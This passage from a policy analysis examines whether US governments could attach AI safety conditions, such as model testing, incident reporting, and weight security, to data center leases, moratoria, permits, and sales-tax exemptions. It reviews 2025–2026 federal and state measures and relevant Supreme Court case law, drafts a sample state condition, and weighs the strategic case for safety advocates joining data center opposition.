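President Trump revoked Biden's order after 190 days. The replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), also offers federal land, along with financial support that could include loans and tax incentives, but it has no terms on model testing. The Energy Department issued its four solicitations for data centers on its land in September and October 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers*. Biden's conditions had been revoked by then, so they apparently never bound a developer.

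Leasing public land is legally the simplest way to impose conditions, because a landlord can ask for almost anything a tenant will accept. But companies can build on private land instead, and a president can drop terms that exist only in an executive order. Some opponents of data centers would also rather have no leases at all. Groetzinger (2026) reports in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* that an effort to keep data centers off public land held up a Senate vote in November 2026. If the effort had succeeded, there would have been no data center leases on that land to attach conditions to.

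### The moratorium bill

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of Sanders's moratorium bill in June 2026 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Senate text covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled racks. The bill would stop upgrades as well as new buildings, which could prevent companies from replacing old chips with better ones.

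The moratorium would end only after Congress passed the laws on utility bills, local consent and federal review mentioned earlier, along with laws that prevent AI from displacing workers, share AI companies' wealth with the public, deny subsidies to new data centers and ensure that those data centers create union jobs. One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. To discourage companies from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

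The federal review would cover AI products "before those products are released". A company could train a powerful model and use it internally without releasing it, so Congress could meet every condition and still leave training uncontrolled. The bill would limit frontier AI mainly during the moratorium, by limiting computing power.

The conditions are also less binding than they look, because one Congress can't bind the next. A later majority could protect ratepayers and repeal the moratorium without requiring the review of AI.

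That choice is still remote. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* also found little support for it in Congress. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has since called for a national moratorium, but both versions of the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

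### What lawmakers did instead

In late 2026, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which makes it easier to build power lines, pipelines and other projects. In return, the law directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, cited an estimate that data centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy.

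The vote came just after the midterms, when 71% of Americans opposed a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Opponents had probably never had more influence, and the law's supporters advertised protection on electricity bills as the concession, leaving AI safety out of their pitch.

Even the protection on electricity bills may shrink. On December 3 the Senate passed a follow-up bill that would exempt data centers used mainly for internet access and communications, Johnson (2026) reports in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*. The environmental law group Earthjustice warned that the exemption might also cover cloud computing and chatbots. The House will likely vote on the bill on December 8.

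Other members of Congress have proposed safety rules without connecting them to data centers. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on AI safety and another on data centers in one package in July 2026, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains. The first would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, but wouldn't let it block their release. The minimum fine of $100,000 a day is less than Anthropic's recent revenue per minute. The second would deny a federal tax break to AI data centers unless they earned a green-building certificate. Warner could have made the tax break depend on model testing instead.

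The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to a power to halt AI systems. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow, suspend or shut down dangerous ones, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on frontier developers' safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Those laws apply to developers directly, so the states didn't need to use data center approvals as leverage.

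No known state data center bill or signed local agreement makes an approval or a tax break depend on the safety of AI models. The ten agreements compared by the Federation of American Scientists deal with matters such as taxes, water and noise. Bills are harder to rule out because the unofficial *Data-center policy tracker* follows 4,257 of them, but even ambitious proposals seem to leave AI safety out. The tracker's summary of a New York bill lists a one-year moratorium, a separate electricity rate class, efficiency goals, benefits for host communities and labor standards. Governor Bob Ferguson of Washington wants "the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country", and his terms, as Robinson describes them in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, cover power, water, clean energy and secrecy.

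| Measure | Applies to data centers? | AI safety term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order 14141 | Yes | Model evaluations, security standards | Revoked in July 2025 |
| Moratorium bill | Yes | Federal approval before release | Not expected to pass |
| BAAJA | Yes | None advertised | Law |
| Washington governor's plan | Yes | None announced | Needs the legislature's approval |
| Warner's model-testing bill | No | Government access before release | Introduced |
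| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Power to order a shutdown | Introduced |
| Three states' frontier AI laws | No | Safety plans, incident reports | Law |

### What a town can demand

The US Supreme Court limits what a government can demand in return for a building permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The agency said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court struck down the condition because access to the beach would not improve that view. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that a demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects.

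*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money, and to cases where a government denies a permit because the owner won't agree to its demands. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), which concerned a $23,420 traffic fee, the Court held that conditions set by legislation are not exempt from the tests.

A town can therefore make a noisy data center pay for a sound wall. It would have much more trouble demanding a payment for AI safety research, because a model trained in Lancaster is no more dangerous to Lancaster than to anywhere else. The cases concern demands for property, so a court might not apply them to a simple testing requirement. But towns have only the powers their states give them, and zoning powers cover the use of land, so a condition about an AI model would probably still fail. Some states are also restricting the grounds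 on which towns can reject permits, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

A company could still accept a safety term voluntarily in a community benefits agreement, but the town would have to enforce it, and its officials could hardly judge whether a model is safe. Even officials with years of data center experience told the Federation of American Scientists that they had learned about such agreements only in the previous six months.

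The company that signs the agreement is often a data center developer like Related Digital, which doesn't make AI models. Its tenant may rent the computing to others, as CoreWeave does, so the same building could be used to train a frontier model one month and answer customers' questions the next. A safety rule at one site also does little if the AI company can train elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an AI developer willing to openly break rules enforced through special chips could move to other computers.

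### What a state can ask for in return for a tax break

A state doesn't owe anyone a tax exemption, so it can attach conditions to one that are unrelated to noise or traffic. Robinson reports that 38 to 40 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. In *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, Collins (2026) says that losing these exemptions could raise a project's costs by upwards of 7%, or about $2.7 billion for a one-gigawatt campus costing $38 billion. The model by Phillips-Robins and his coauthors gives about $3.4 billion.

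The Constitution still limits the conditions states can attach to approvals. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that California couldn't make veterans sign a loyalty oath to get a property tax exemption. AI companies might argue that their models' output is speech too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a federal approval system could have enough procedural safeguards even if the First Amendment protects language models. A state that tries to control what companies do in other states may also violate the constitutional rules on interstate commerce.

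The Trump administration opposes many state AI laws. Its December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. The order also asked for a federal law that would override many of them but spare state rules on data center infrastructure. A safety condition on a data center tax break could count as either an AI law to be overridden or an infrastructure rule to be spared.

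### A sample condition

A state could write something like this:

> Equipment in a data center of 100 megawatts or more is exempt from sales tax only if each company that trains frontier AI models there certifies every year that, for every frontier model it trains anywhere, (1) a state-approved independent evaluator tested the model for severe risks before the company released it or put it into wide internal use; (2) the company reported serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days; and (3) an outside auditor confirmed that the company met a named security standard for protecting model weights. If a company fails to certify, or certifies falsely, the owner of the equipment must repay that year's exemption with interest.

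The state would also have to define a frontier model, for example by the amount of computing used to train it.

| Possible problem | How the condition fares |
|---|---|
| No connection to local effects | Probably passes, because it governs a tax break and not a permit |
| Speech and interstate commerce | Uncertain, because it reaches models trained in other states |
| The owner isn't the AI company | Workable if the owner puts the same duties in its leases |
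| One building has many uses | Workable, but the owner must find out which tenants train frontier models |
| Training can move | Moving one training run doesn't help, but leaving the building altogether does |
| The state can't inspect a model | Depends on finding competent, independent evaluators |
| Other states offer the exemption without conditions | Weak, unless several states adopt it or the site is unusually good |

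The hardest choice is whether to include the word "anywhere." If the state leaves it out, a company could train its riskiest model in another state and keep the exemption. But including it means the state is using a tax break on one building to regulate a company's conduct across the country, which gives the company a better case in court.

Competition between states limits how expensive a state can make its safety conditions more than the size of the exemption does. If testing, reports and audits cost $20 million a year, they would cost $200 million over ten years. Opening a one-gigawatt site a month earlier is worth at least $210 million, on the cautious estimate given earlier. A state that can supply power one month sooner than its rivals could therefore impose these conditions and keep the data center.

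A condition that allowed someone to halt training would cost a company far more. A one-year delay at a gigawatt site costs about $5.4 billion in the Phillips-Robins model, so a company ordered to stop for a year might well give back a $3.4 billion tax exemption and continue training. It could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers, but it would also fall behind its competitors. Tax exemptions could probably persuade companies to share information and improve security. Those measures may make frontier AI safer, but they wouldn't slow its growth unless someone could act on a bad test result.

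### Whether safety advocates should join the bargaining

Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium the only leverage that could force democratic control of AI. The LessWrong post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* is less favorable to moratoria as policy, but would tolerate parts of one if that strengthened the opposition to AI and gave safety advocates a stake in it. Several states will soon be writing rules. Two days after the election, Ruddock reported that the governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine had called for moratoria until statewide rules passed, and that Kansas and Alaska looked likely to get governors who had done the same.

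*Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* argues that a moratorium probably wouldn't slow AI much, and would associate AI safety with weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism. The resulting backlash could make more important regulation harder to pass. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* adds that construction would move to places with looser rules, and the leverage from having data centers at home would be lost.

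The coalition's own demands can also conflict with safety conditions. Neighbors who want a ban don't want an approval with safety terms attached. If campaigners persuade a state to repeal its tax exemption, as Ferguson proposes, the state can no longer attach conditions to that exemption.

Safety terms are also the easiest to give up in a negotiation, because their benefits go mostly to people who live elsewhere. Suppose a town of 10,000 people can have $20 million, or $15 million and a safety condition worth $5 billion to the country. The town has about 0.003% of the American population, so its share of the benefit is about $150,000. Its council would rationally take the extra $5 million, although the country would lose a thousand times as much. A state with a tenth of the country's population would get $500 million of the benefit, so it should choose the condition.

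The federal record suggests that even a national government may not keep such terms in place. Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended both its payment and testing terms. The promise that developers would cover their power costs returned in the March 2026 pledge, and BAAJA then made a version of it law. Model testing returned in June 2026 as a voluntary program, according to King & Spalding. The two terms did not conflict, but far more voters were complaining about their electricity bills than asking for model evaluations.
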